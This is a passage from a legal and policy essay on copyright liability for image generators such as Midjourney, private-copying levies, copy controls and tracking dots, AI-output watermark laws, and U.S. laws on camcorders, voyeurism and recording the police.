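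In July 2026 Midjourney asked the judge, John Kronstadt, to reject the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that the studios had not alleged that it actively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that *Cox* does not bar claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. They are right about the law, so the motion should depend on whether the Explore page and the other marketing they describe count as promoting infringement.

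The motion was still pending on 17 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The court has combined the Warner Bros. suit with the first one. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos, with captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. A named person must swear that Midjourney has left nothing out. The captions could matter to the output claims as well as to training, because Midjourney will find it harder to attribute the results to its subscribers if it knowingly collected thousands of pictures labelled "Darth Vader". Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that the studios must hand over some information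 about their own use of AI.

No court has yet decided whether Midjourney or its subscribers make the pictures.

### A machine sold once and a service run every day

Stevens stressed in *Sony* that the company's only contact with Betamax users came at the sale. After that, it could not see what they recorded or stop them. A court order against the machine would also have taken it away from everyone, including people who recorded baseball with the league's permission. Both facts made it reasonable not to hold the manufacturer liable.

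Neither fact fits Midjourney well. It receives every prompt, makes every picture on computers it controls, and already refuses many requests for nudity or violence. A judge could order it to block images of Darth Vader without preventing anyone from making unrelated pictures.

*Cox* leaves unclear whether this difference matters. Cox also ran a continuing service, and Thomas applied the rule from *Sony* to it without asking whether a continuing relationship should change the rule. He stated the test for "the provider of a service", which plainly describes Midjourney. But in setting out the facts, he observed that internet providers have limited knowledge of how people use their services and cannot directly control that use. A judge who wanted to treat Midjourney differently could rely on that observation. I doubt most will on a contributory claim, because Thomas did not make his rule depend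 on those facts, and he wrote that failing to stop known infringement is never enough.

Vicarious liability suits a company with Midjourney's degree of control much better. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the *Cox* case, and Midjourney's July motion challenges only the contributory claim. The studios argue that Midjourney can control what its subscribers make because it chooses the training pictures and blocks some prompts. They add that famous characters attract customers and that Midjourney's more expensive plans let subscribers make more pictures. That ties its income to the copying more closely than Cox's flat fee did, but the studios must still show that subscribers come for the characters and not just to make pictures.

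This approach also has drawbacks. A block on the words "Darth Vader" would miss a request for a tall villain in a black helmet and cape, so Midjourney would need to check the finished pictures too. Software that recognises the character can't reliably tell a parody from a bootleg poster, and a company that fears damages of up to $150,000 a work will refuse both. Midjourney's refusal to draw nudes is now evidence against it in a dispute about cartoon characters. If judges treat existing safeguards as proof of control, developers will have a reason not to build them.

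Developers also fall on both sides of the distinction between a sale and a service. Stability AI cannot supervise downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion, just as Sony could not supervise the Betamaxes it had sold, so the *Sony* rule fits those copies almost as well as it fit the Betamax in 1984. If courts hold only the companies with control liable, people who want unlicensed pictures of characters such as Darth Vader will have a good reason to run a model at home.

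## Levies on copying equipment and controls built into it

Sony's victory in 1984 left the film studios with no payment for home recording and no say in how recorders worked. By then, West Germany had spent nearly twenty years allowing copying machines but charging for private copying through a *levy*, a charge on the machines or blank media whose proceeds are shared among copyright owners. Congress later tried a small levy, as well as controls built into the machines that block some copies or mark them. Lawmakers now propose levies for generative AI and have begun to require marks on its output.

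### Germany's levy on tape recorders

The German levy began with a licence that almost nobody bought, according to the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz's chapter in Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012). In 1950 GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers, proposed that every tape recorder owner pay for permission to record music. The licence cost DM 10 a year, and later DM 12. By the mid-1960s the industry had sold about three million recorders in Germany, but only about 5,000 private owners had bought the licence.

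In 1955 Germany's Federal Supreme Court agreed with GEMA that home taping infringed copyright, and it told manufacturers to warn their customers. The warnings changed little, and GEMA then asked the court to make manufacturers collect buyers' names from dealers so that it could check what they recorded. The court refused in 1964 because the constitution protected the home and a list of names would not show who had copied what. It suggested that manufacturers could instead pay a lump sum and recover the money through their prices.

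Parliament took up the idea in the Copyright Act of 1965. From January 1966 people could record music at home, and the makers and importers of recorders paid a levy of up to 5% of the factory price. The levy raised about DM 4 million in its first year and six times as much in 1978. GEMA could collect from a few companies with known addresses instead of from millions of people it could never have traced. But customers who wanted to dictate letters or record birdsong paid as much as those who copied records.

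The Act's wording also helped the levy last. It covered any equipment "suitable" for copying broadcasts and recordings, so the levy applied to cassette and video recorders when they arrived. Parliament added blank tapes in 1985, and the levy now covers mobile phones.

### Europe's levies today

Austria adopted a levy about fifteen years after Germany, followed by France in 1985, the Netherlands in 1990, and Spain and Italy in 1992. Britain nearly adopted one in the 1980s but yielded to opposition from tape manufacturers and consumer groups. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) lists 31 European countries with a payment system and puts worldwide income at more than €1 billion a year. It estimates the cost at €1.14 to €3.19 a person, depending on how many devices a household buys. CISAC represents the societies that collect the money, so its praise for levies deserves some caution.

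In Germany, ZPÜ, the agency that collects the levy for GEMA and other societies, took in €205.0 million in 2023 and €182.1 million in 2024. Its income rose to €199.1 million in 2025, according to its latest accounts. Its costs that year were €8.2 million, about 4% of its income, though the societies it pays make their own deductions.

Levies raise about as much as they did in 2007 to 2010 after adjusting for inflation, according to CISAC. *Smartphones, PC… la taxe Copie privée pourrait augmenter de 100 millions d'euros* (Rees, 2026) reports that French copyright owners want levies to raise roughly €100 million more, partly by counting copies kept in the cloud and charging for computers. Finland instead pays creators from the state budget, so phone buyers don't pay a levy, but the money can be reduced by spending cuts. The government halved the payment to €5.5 million in 2024, according to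 CISAC.

Levies have given copyright holders a steady, modest income without anyone inspecting private homes. It is less certain that they compensate for a real loss. Since 2001, EU law has tied the payment to the harm that private copying causes, but that harm is as hard to measure as it was for photocopied journals.

### The American levy that missed the computer

In the early 1980s Senator Charles Mathias and Representative Don Edwards proposed to legalise home video recording in return for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Rival bills would have legalised it with no royalty. Electronics companies campaigned against the royalty, and Congress passed neither version. After the *Sony* ruling the studios had little left to offer in exchange for a royalty, because time-shifting was already lawful.

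Record companies had more leverage over digital audio tape, which made copies as good as the original. They threatened lawsuits, and in 1990 a group of songwriters and music publishers sued Sony. Manufacturers preferred to pay a levy, which the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 set at 2% of the maker's or importer's selling price for digital audio recorders, generally between $1 and $8 a machine, and 3% for blank digital tapes and discs. In return, the Act barred infringement suits over consumers' non-commercial copying with such equipment.

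The Act also limited serial copying. A recorder had to let its owner copy a bought disc, but it had to write a code onto the copy. Other recorders read the code and would not copy the copy. The owner of a disc could therefore tape it for a friend, but the friend could not make a perfect copy of that tape. In Wired (1992), the programmer Richard Stallman attacked the deal behind the Act, under which manufacturers would "cripple" their own machines.

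The computer industry did not want to pay the levy, so Congress limited the Act to devices designed or marketed mainly to make digital audio recordings. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player that held about an hour of music in the compressed MP3 format. The record industry's trade association sued because Diamond had neither paid the levy nor installed the serial-copy control.

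The association lost in *RIAA v. Diamond* (1999). The Rio took its music from a computer's hard drive, and the federal appeals court held that a hard drive was not a "digital music recording" under the Act because it also contained programs and other data. The Act didn't cover the computer either, since recording music was not its main purpose. People could therefore copy a song from a disc to a computer to a player without using any device subject to the levy or the copying controls.

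Digital audio tape never sold well to consumers, and Hugenholtz calls the importance of the American levy "negligible". CISAC reports that Japan's levy income fell sharply because the list of covered devices was not kept up to date. Germany's broader wording avoided that problem but led to repeated litigation over which new machines the levy should cover.

### Proposals to charge AI companies

In November 2026 the German government proposed a European scheme under which AI providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video in the EU that competes with human work (Cornelißen, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, 2026). The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that payment should not depend on whether anyone can recognise an existing work in the output. She wanted to avoid disputes over which works a company had used and whether European law governs training done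 in America.

Collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to copyright owners who let developers train on their work free of charge. Owners who refused could negotiate their own licences. A little-known illustrator would have a reason to join, since no AI company is likely to negotiate with her, but she would get nothing from the scheme if she objected to training on principle.

GEMA (2026) told the German parliament in February that it favours rules on output as well as training. An executive of VG Wort, the writers' society, had outlined a similar payment the year before. Both societies would administer the money and deduct their costs. Initiative Urheberrecht, an alliance of creators' groups, accepts payment for output only as a supplement and wants developers to obtain permission before they train.

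*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the European digital policy group Open Future, proposes a charge on revenue instead. Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into one fund. Copyright owners would lose the right to exclude such content from training, though they could still put work behind a paywall and license it. Most of the money would go to creators and copyright owners, with a fixed share for libraries, museums and similar institutions. The French developer Mistral has separately called for a levy. A predictable charge would suit a smaller company that can't negotiate thousands of licences.

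Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy-funded pool for open information but opposes an individual right to payment. Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), a brief that Meta paid for, defends the present system, arguing that letting copyright owners opt out of training is already a balanced approach. The German government warned that new rules could make AI models more expensive or harder to get.

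These plans share the tape levy's main strength, because a few large providers are easy to bill. Dividing the money is harder. A music society can use sales and broadcasts as a rough guide to what people tape, but generated pictures have no equivalent. Payments may also stop at the publisher. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports the concern that training licences pay the rights owner, who is often not the author. Open Future would guarantee authors and performers a share.

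Thirteen EU countries, led by Germany, have called for a law that makes AI companies pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). They support payment in general, but not necessarily a charge on output. The European Commission plans a package that includes copyright for the second quarter of 2027 but has not said whether it will adopt the German idea.

### Recorders that had to obey a signal

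The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 went further than the 1992 Act by requiring manufacturers to design video recorders around one company's technology. Since 1985, studios had put a signal from that company, Macrovision, on their cassettes. The signal exploited automatic gain control, a circuit that measures the strength of an incoming picture and adjusts the recording to suit. Macrovision added false pulses to the part of the signal outside the visible picture. The pulses had little effect on a television, but they made a recorder measure the signal as very strong and turn the level down, so the copy came out dark, unsteady or scrambled.

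The pulses worked only if the recorder had the right kind of circuit, and a manufacturer could design one that ignored them. Starting eighteen months after the Act passed, Section 1201(k) prohibited anyone from making, importing or selling a new VHS recorder in the United States unless it responded to the pulses. The rule also covered 8mm camcorders when they recorded from another machine, but expressly exempted pictures that came through the lens. Beta recorders, which had almost disappeared by then, were exempt until sales reached 1,000 in a year.

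Congress also barred the studios from using the signal to stop people from recording ordinary television broadcasts, though they could use it on prerecorded cassettes and pay-per-view films. This limit preserved the time-shifting that *Sony* had protected, and it is the provision's best feature. An owner still couldn't copy a short extract from a protected cassette for a lawful purpose such as criticism, because the circuit blocked copying regardless of its purpose.

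The mandate probably had little effect of its own, because most recorders already reacted to the signal and people who wanted to defeat it could buy a box that cleaned up the picture. The statute covered analogue recorders just as DVDs and computers were replacing them. It remains in force but applies to almost no new machines.

### How a copier recognises money

Colour copiers raised a problem separate from copyright, because making a good copy of a banknote is a crime for almost anyone. In the 1990s copier makers began to build in banknote detectors, and central banks designed notes that the detectors could recognise. The best-known mark is a group of five small rings, which the computer scientist Markus Kuhn described in 2002 after a copier would not copy his banknote. On the American $20 note issued in 2003, the zeros of tiny yellow 20s form this pattern.

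The copier scans the sheet for rings of the right size and spacing, whichever way the note is turned. If it finds them, it stops or prints a spoiled copy. A group of central banks developed a second system for personal computers, using software that recognises protected notes, and supplied it to makers of scanners, printers and image editors. Adobe confirmed in 2004 that it had put the software in Photoshop. No American statute required any of this. The companies lost few sales by helping, and none wanted its products to be known as the best for counterfeiting.

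The counterfeiting figures do not clearly show that the detectors worked. According to the US Secret Service, digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40% in 2002. Inkjet and laser printers accounted for nearly 60% of the value of counterfeits recovered in 2013. The spread of cheap home printers over the same years probably explains much of the rise. These figures are also shares, so they can grow because fewer counterfeiters use printing presses. Without the detectors, the increase might have been larger.

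Canada's record looks much better. The Bank of Canada counted 470 counterfeits per million notes in circulation in 2004, and fewer than 50 by 2010. Its new notes carried the rings, but they also had a metallic stripe that a printer can't reproduce. During those years the bank also trained shop staff to check notes, and police pursued the largest counterfeiting operations. Any of these could have caused most of the fall. The detectors probably stopped some casual copying at the office, but neither country's totals can isolate that effect.

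### Tracking dots

Many colour laser printers and copiers also leave a code on every page. The machine repeats a grid of yellow dots, each about a tenth of a millimetre across, over the sheet. The dots are almost invisible on white paper in ordinary light but show up under blue light and magnification. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the grid from one Xerox model and found that it contained the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. An investigator with a counterfeit note can read the serial number and ask the manufacturer or dealer to identify the buyer.

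The dots help only after someone finds the page, too late to prevent its printing, and they identify a printer that many people may share. They also mark innocent pages. In 2017 *The Intercept* published a leaked report from the US National Security Agency with the dots still visible, and outside researchers read the date and the printer's serial number from them. The FBI said it found the leaker, Reality Winner, through other evidence. Six people had printed the report, and she had emailed the news site from her work computer. But the dots could expose a more careful source.

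In 1964, GEMA asked a German court for a similar way to link copying to the person who bought the machine, and the court refused. Printer makers agreed to the dots privately, so no legislature publicly considered the court's objection. In 2018, researchers at Dresden's technical university examined pages from 141 printers and published software that hides the code by adding more dots. A determined counterfeiter can use this software, but most people who print a letter don't know the code exists.

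### Marks on AI output

Three large jurisdictions now require marks on the output of generative AI. Unlike tracking dots, these marks are meant to show that a picture is artificial, not who asked for it.

| Law | Start | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Required in the file's data | Required where content could mislead the public |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Required for images, video and sound from services with more than a million monthly users | The service must offer one; the user decides |
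| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Required for text, images, video and sound | Required for deepfakes, except in purely personal use |

The EU's 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden mark. China's rules go furthest in binding people other than AI providers. Platforms there must check for the mark and label content that carries it, and users may not maliciously remove it. But a provider may give a user a file without the visible label on request if it keeps a record for at least six months. California will require large platforms to show information about a file's origin from 2027, and will require makers of new cameras to offer a mark for genuine photographs from 2028.

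How well a mark survives depends on where it is stored. The simplest kind is a note in the file's data, which a screenshot does not copy. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a note to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description.

A watermark in the picture itself is much harder to remove. It changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that software can find. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) reported identifying more than 90% of generated images after they were cropped to a tenth of their area, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. The same year, Zhao and colleagues tested deliberate removal and found that ordinary changes such as compression and altered brightness removed one robust watermark from no more than 3% of pictures. Adding noise to each picture and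 having a generative model redraw it removed the watermark from 93 to 99%.

These marks should therefore survive most careless sharing, but not deliberate removal by someone who wants to deceive. People who run a model on their own computers can avoid them. The first public version of Stable Diffusion added a watermark in a separate step, which a user could switch off by deleting a line of code. California will forbid sites that host models from knowingly offering ones that leave no mark, which may reduce the supply but won't affect copies already downloaded. Viewers might also come to trust any picture without a mark, which would make an unmarked fake more convincing than it is now.

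### Why a harmful picture is harder to recognise

Banknotes are easy to detect because central banks, the victims of counterfeiting, design them. A central bank can put rings on every note, give manufacturers the means to find them, and issue a new design if counterfeiters learn to avoid them. There are also only a few hundred designs to recognise. Detecting a fake picture of a real woman is harder because her face has no such mark and the picture may never have existed before.

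The detector also works without any information about the user. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to make a full-size, double-sided copy of a $20 note, so a machine that blocks every such copy does little harm. But the same picture of a person can be lawful or unlawful depending on facts outside the picture. An actor may have licensed her replica to the studio, or the studio may have made it without asking. A video of a candidate may be a joke on a comedian's page and a fraud in a message to voters. Software can estimate what a picture shows, but it cannot determine consent or purpose from the image alone.

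AI watermarks don't solve this, because they record how a picture was made. A harmless birthday card and a fake endorsement can carry the same mark, and a real photograph published to humiliate someone carries none. Pictures that victims have already reported are more like banknotes, because a computer can compare new uploads with a known original. For new pictures, a developer can refuse categories of request for which it expects few lawful uses, such as sexual images of real people. For other requests, it must guess the user's purpose, which photocopier makers never had to do.

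## Laws on where and whom a camcorder or camera phone may film

A camcorder, like an image generator, can't tell whether someone has consented. Lawmakers who worried about camcorders and camera phones therefore mostly regulated the people using them rather than the devices. Some rules covered a specific act, such as recording a film in a cinema or filming up a stranger's skirt. Others covered nearly any recording made on a farm, or any picture taken for sexual pleasure. American courts have been much less willing to uphold the broad rules.

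### Recording a film in a cinema

The 1998 law on video recorders exempted pictures that came through a lens, so it did not cover pointing a camcorder at a cinema screen. The *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005* made it a federal crime to knowingly record or transmit, or try to record or transmit, any part of a film in a cinema without the copyright owner's permission. A first offence carries up to three years in prison and a later one up to six. Cinema staff may detain a suspect for a reasonable time, and the suspect can't sue them for it.

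According to the House Judiciary Committee's 2005 report of the same name, a typical offender recorded a film at a preview or on its opening weekend, then sold the recording to a factory that made cheap DVDs from it. Other recordings went online. The film industry's trade association told Congress that camcorders were the source of more than 90% of the first illegal copies of films on the internet.

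The committee wanted a narrow offence. The offence did not cover taking still photographs, recording a film from a television at home, a salesperson filming a widescreen set to demonstrate a camcorder, or a student copying a clip in class. Carrying a camera into a cinema could count as evidence but was not enough on its own to convict, which protected tourists who arrived with a camcorder after a day of sightseeing.

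The law's weakness is that it allows no fair use defence. The committee's report asked prosecutors not to charge people whose recording would be fair use, but that request isn't binding. State laws had the same problem. In 2007, police in Arlington, Virginia, charged 19-year-old Jhannet Sejas after she recorded about 20 seconds of *Transformers* to show her younger brother. She pleaded guilty and paid a $71 fine.

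The first person convicted under the federal law was Curtis Salisbury, a 19-year-old Missouri cinema employee who admitted recording films including *Bewitched* and uploading them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Guilty Plea to New Federal Law Prohibiting Camcording Films* (2005). The first trial followed in April 2006. Cinema employees and a mall guard had caught a 70-year-old man named Sandoval recording *The Legend of Zorro* on its opening day, and a jury convicted him after three days, according to the Department's *Los Angeles Man Convicted under New Statute for Pirating Movie* (2006). LawFuel's *Operation Has Yielded First Convictions in U.S. for Camcording* reports only two camcording convictions from a federal anti-piracy operation running since 2005. No reliable national total exists for the years since, but prosecutions seem to have been rare.

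The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *First Camcordering Arrest* that prosecutors did not need the new offence to arrest Salisbury, because uploading the films was already a crime. The offence mattered more for someone like Sandoval, whom staff stopped before he could distribute his recording of *Zorro*.

Nobody has shown that the Act reduced the number of pirated recordings. For years afterwards the film industry still attributed about 90% of early pirate copies to camcorders, but that share could have stayed the same while the total rose or fell. Studios also began hiding codes in the projected picture to identify the cinema. They later released many films online within weeks, which gave pirates a much better copy than a camcorder could.

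The law has lasted with only one amendment, in 2008, according to GovInfo. It covers any device that can record a film, whatever the device's main purpose, so it applied to phones and camera glasses without a new statute. In 2014 federal agents questioned a man in an Ohio cinema for wearing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. They let him go after finding that he had not recorded the film.

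### Why peeping laws missed pictures taken in public

Most laws against voyeurism dealt with someone who looked through a window at a person undressing. Legislators assumed that the victim would be in a private room and at least partly naked. Neither assumption held when a man used a camera phone to photograph under the skirt of a fully dressed woman on a train.

On the morning of 11 August 2010, a passenger on a Boston trolley saw Michael Robertson holding his phone at his waist. Its screen showed the upper leg of the woman opposite him. That afternoon a second passenger saw him aiming the phone at another woman, photographed him with her own phone and sent the pictures to the transit police. The next day a policewoman in a dress sat opposite him as a decoy. He held the phone two or three feet from her for about a minute, and officers arrested him.

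In 2004, Massachusetts made it a crime to secretly photograph a person "who is nude or partially nude". Prosecutors argued that a picture up a skirt exposed a private part of the body and so made the woman partially nude. Justice Margot Botsford rejected this argument in *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014). She reasoned that "is" described the woman, not the picture, and that a woman in a skirt is not partially nude, whatever she has on underneath. Botsford agreed that a woman on a trolley could reasonably expect strangers not to photograph up her skirt, but the legislature had not made that expectation part of the offence.

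The court ruled on 5 March 2014. Legislators passed a new bill the next day, according to the ABA Journal's *Upskirt photos not illegal under Mass. law, state high court rules*, and the governor signed it a day later. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Unlawful Sexual Surveillance* covers secret pictures of a person's intimate parts, "whether naked or covered", taken under or around their clothing, if a reasonable person would think the public could not see those parts. The maximum penalty is two and a half years in jail and a $5,000 fine, or more if the victim is a child.

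In *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento* (2017), a man who had secretly filmed on a public ferry argued that the legislature had meant the amendment to cover public places but had failed to write it that way. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction. The amendment's wording was still in force in August 2026, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 105*.

Courts in Washington in 2002 and Georgia in 2016 found similar gaps, holding that voyeurism laws did not cover upskirt pictures taken in shops because a shop was not a private place. Both legislatures then changed the law.

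Congress avoided this gap in the *Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act makes it a crime to deliberately capture an image of someone's "private area" without consent, when the person could reasonably expect it to be out of public view. It applies "regardless of whether that person is in a public or private place". It protects a private area even when underwear covers it, so prosecutors need not argue about partial nudity. The maximum sentence is one year. But the Act applies only in places under federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and American ships at sea, so it does not cover a Boston trolley.

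### The Texas ban on photography with a sexual motive

Texas avoided the gap in Massachusetts's law by writing a much broader one, which made it a crime to photograph or record anyone without consent and with intent "to arouse or gratify the sexual desire of any person". This provision applied everywhere except bathrooms and private dressing rooms, which a separate provision covered.

In 2011 parents complained that Ronald Thompson was taking pictures of children at a San Antonio water park. Police found 73 photographs of children in swimsuits on his camera, and prosecutors charged him with 26 counts, but in September 2014 Texas's highest criminal court voted eight to one to strike down the ban on taking such pictures.

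In *Ex parte Ronald Thompson* (2014), Presiding Judge Sharon Keller rejected Texas's argument that photography merely records light and is not speech. She wrote that photographs are as expressive as paintings, and that the First Amendment must protect making them as well as showing them. The law therefore depended on the photographer's sexual intent. An intent to threaten can remove constitutional protection from speech because threats are unlawful, but sexual thoughts are lawful and could not turn a lawful act into a crime. Texas's indecent exposure law requires the same sexual intent, but Keller distinguished it because exposing oneself is not protected speech.

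The state also offered to narrow the law by treating people in public as having consented to pictures of whatever they let others see. The judges refused because Texas law defines consent as actual agreement. They worried that the government could use the broader meaning to justify filming everyone in public all the time. The offer was also odd because it would probably have led to Thompson's acquittal.

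Keller accepted that the state had a compelling interest in stopping pictures taken up a skirt or inside a home. But legislators could have banned those acts directly, and the law they wrote could also have covered an entertainment reporter who photographed an attractive celebrity on the street.

The prosecutors' association TDCAA (2014) objected that using a tool is not always speech, even if the tool can produce protected speech. The objection is somewhat persuasive when a man photographs strangers and shows the pictures to nobody. But if the Constitution protected only publication, police could stop a witness from filming an arrest before she had anything to publish.

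Texas passed a replacement in June 2015, now in the Texas Penal Code's *Invasive Visual Recording* (2025). Its rule on hidden parts of the body is close to the federal one:

| Element | Federal Act of 2004 | Texas law struck down in 2014 | Texas replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body part | Genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast, naked or in underwear | Any | Much the same parts, naked or clothed |
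| Place | Public or private, if the person could expect to undress unseen or the part to be hidden | Anywhere except a bathroom or private dressing room | Anywhere, if the person could expect the part to be hidden |
| Consent | None | None | None |
| Intent | To capture the image | To arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | To invade the person's privacy |

All three laws require a lack of consent, so consent can't explain why the old Texas law failed. That law didn't specify a body part, and the place hardly mattered, so the difference between a crime and a holiday snapshot depended on the photographer's motive. A Texas appeals court upheld the law's replacement in *Ex parte Metzger* (2020).

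The broad law also failed the people it should have protected. Texas had no equivalent ban on upskirt pictures for the nine months between the ruling and the replacement, and old convictions became open to challenge. In *Gonzalez, Jose D* (2022), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals set aside a man's conviction under the old law, though it said he was not "actually innocent".

Requiring proof of a sexual motive can also make a law too narrow. Parliament's 2019 ban on upskirting in England and Wales required proof that the offender wanted sexual gratification or wanted to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. A man who took such pictures only to sell them could argue that he had neither aim, even though his victim lost just as much privacy.

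### Phones that make a noise

Japan and South Korea tried to make secret photography harder by changing the design of phones. Soon after the first camera phones appeared, Japanese networks and manufacturers adopted a shutter sound that the owner could not switch off. South Korea's telecommunications standards body set a similar rule in 2004, at 60 to 68 decibels, roughly as loud as conversation. Neither country passed a statute requiring the sound, but the companies cooperated, much as copier makers did to prevent the copying of banknotes.

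The shutter sound makes sense on a quiet train, where it can alert the victim and everyone nearby. But it doesn't prevent the picture, and people can easily avoid it by using a silent camera app, a phone from abroad or a camera hidden in a wall. The sound also annoys people who photograph sleeping babies or documents in a library. In a South Korean government survey in 2023, about 85% of 3,851 respondents wanted to be able to turn it off.

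Crime figures show no sign that the shutter sound had a large effect. South Korean prosecutions for illegal filming rose from 585 in 2008 to 6,615 in 2017. Japanese police made more than 5,000 arrests for secret photography in 2021, about three times as many as in 2010. Smartphones spread quickly in those years and more victims may have gone to the police, so the totals could have risen even if the sound prevented some offences. Nobody has a good comparison with similar phones that were silent. In 2023 Japan, which had relied mainly on local ordinances, made it a national offence to secretly photograph intimate body parts or underwear, with a maximum of three years in prison.

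### Recording the police

The second passenger on Robertson's trolley photographed him without his consent, and her pictures helped the police identify him. A general ban on photographing strangers would have made her pictures illegal too. Laws on recording sound came close to such a ban, and police used them against people who filmed officers at work.

In October 2007 Simon Glik, a Boston lawyer, saw three officers arresting a young man on Boston Common and thought they were using too much force. He stood about ten feet away and filmed them on his phone. When he confirmed it was recording sound, they arrested him under the state's wiretap law, which forbids secret recording. Glik had held the phone in plain view, and a judge dismissed the charge. He then sued, and in *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment so clearly protected filming police in a public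 place that the officers could not claim immunity. Boston paid him $170,000.

Illinois had a harsher law, which made it a felony to record a conversation without everyone's consent, even one shouted in the street. Recording a police officer could bring up to fifteen years in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to record officers in Chicago and sued the local prosecutor, Anita Alvarez, before she could charge its staff. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court ordered her not to enforce the law against them. Judge Richard Posner dissented, partly because crime victims and informants talk to police in public and may not want a stranger to record them.

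Posner had identified a real problem, but the Illinois law handled it poorly because it also protected officers whose conversations were not private. The Illinois Supreme Court struck the law down in 2014, and legislators replaced it with a law against secretly recording private conversations. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on the right to record police, although most federal appeals courts now recognise it. An arrest can still stop someone from recording even if the charge later fails, as the charge against Glik did.

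### Cameras on farms and outside celebrities' homes

Animal welfare groups often send people to work on farms with hidden cameras. Several states responded by banning the recordings. Utah's 2012 law made it a crime in some circumstances to film a farm's operations without permission. The first person charged, Amy Meyer, had filmed a slaughterhouse from the roadside. Prosecutors dropped the case, and a federal judge struck down the law in 2017.

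Idaho passed its law in 2014, after an activist filmed workers beating cows at a dairy. A federal appeals court struck down the recording ban in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Wasden* (2018). The court noted that the ban covered video but not photographs of the same events, which made little sense if legislators wanted to protect property or privacy. But it upheld a ban on obtaining a farm's records by lying, because that caused a definite injury. In 2021 another appeals court struck down much of Kansas's law, which punished people who filmed with intent to damage the business. The intent requirement singled out critics, since someone filming an advertisement for the farm would not intend to damage it.

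In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld Iowa's 2021 law, which increases the punishment for trespassers who use or leave a camera on any property. An employee with permission to be there does not commit this offence by filming, so the law does much less than earlier versions to stop undercover investigations.

California also used trespass against paparazzi. Its 1998 law, passed the year after Princess Diana died in a car pursued by photographers, lets people sue anyone who trespasses to photograph their personal or family life. It also covers photographers who stay outside but use a powerful lens or microphone to capture what they could otherwise have captured only by trespassing. Courts can award up to three times the actual damages. The law filled part of the gap that American privacy torts had left, but few celebrities sued, and pictures taken on an ordinary street stayed lawful. In 2010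 the state increased the penalties for reckless driving by people chasing a picture to sell. A photographer charged with pursuing Justin Bieber challenged that law, and an appeals court upheld it in *Raef v. Superior Court* (2015) because dangerous driving was already a crime.

### A drafting rule for AI images

These cases suggest that courts uphold offences defined by a specific act and harm, but strike down those defined by motive or by image-making in general. Future rulings can test this claim. The Bieber case requires one qualification, which is that a motive may increase the punishment for an act that is already unlawful, but it should not make an otherwise lawful picture a crime.

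One recent ruling counts against the claim. Oregon generally forbids recording a face-to-face conversation without telling the speakers, even in public, with exceptions that include openly recording police. The federal appeals court for the region upheld that law in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025). The law concerns sound and mostly lets people record if they announce it, so it is less restrictive than Illinois's was, but it is still broad.

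The filming laws also can't simply be extended to cover AI. Botsford's reading of "a person who is partially nude" would exclude a fake nude made from a holiday photograph, because the woman was dressed when she was photographed. Rules about where people may film don't help either, since the scene in the fake never happened. Legislators must instead specify what the image shows, whether viewers can identify a real person in it, and what the defendant did with it, as laws on sharing intimate images try to do. Banning every AI picture of a real person made without consent would repeat the mistake of the 1912 bill on faked photographs, while limiting the ban to people with a sexual motive would repeat the one Texas made.

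Minnesota's election law is a harder case that tests the claim. It covers a fairly specific act, sharing a realistic deepfake without the consent of the person shown, but it also requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. Campaigning against a candidate and trying to influence an election are both lawful. If judges uphold the law mainly because of the intent requirement, the claim is wrong about motive. If they strike it down, legislators could try replacing that requirement with proof that the fake deceived voters and caused a definite harm.

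## Intimate images and the duty to remove them

Laws on secret filming punish the person who takes the picture. They don't cover a man who posts a nude photograph that his former girlfriend took of herself and sent him, or strangers who pass it on, because nobody photographed her against her will. American lawmakers first punished the spread of sexual images of children and later did the same for images of adults shared without their consent. In 2025 Congress also required websites to take such images down on request.

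### Why selling the pictures became a crime

By 1982 the federal government and 47 states had laws against using children to make pornography, but twelve of those states punished only production. Producers worked in secret, but the shops that sold their films were easy to find. New York's 1977 law let prosecutors charge a seller even if the film was not legally obscene. Paul Ferber, who owned a Manhattan bookshop, sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. A jury acquitted him of the obscenity charges but convicted him under the provision that did not require obscenity, and he received 45 days in prison.

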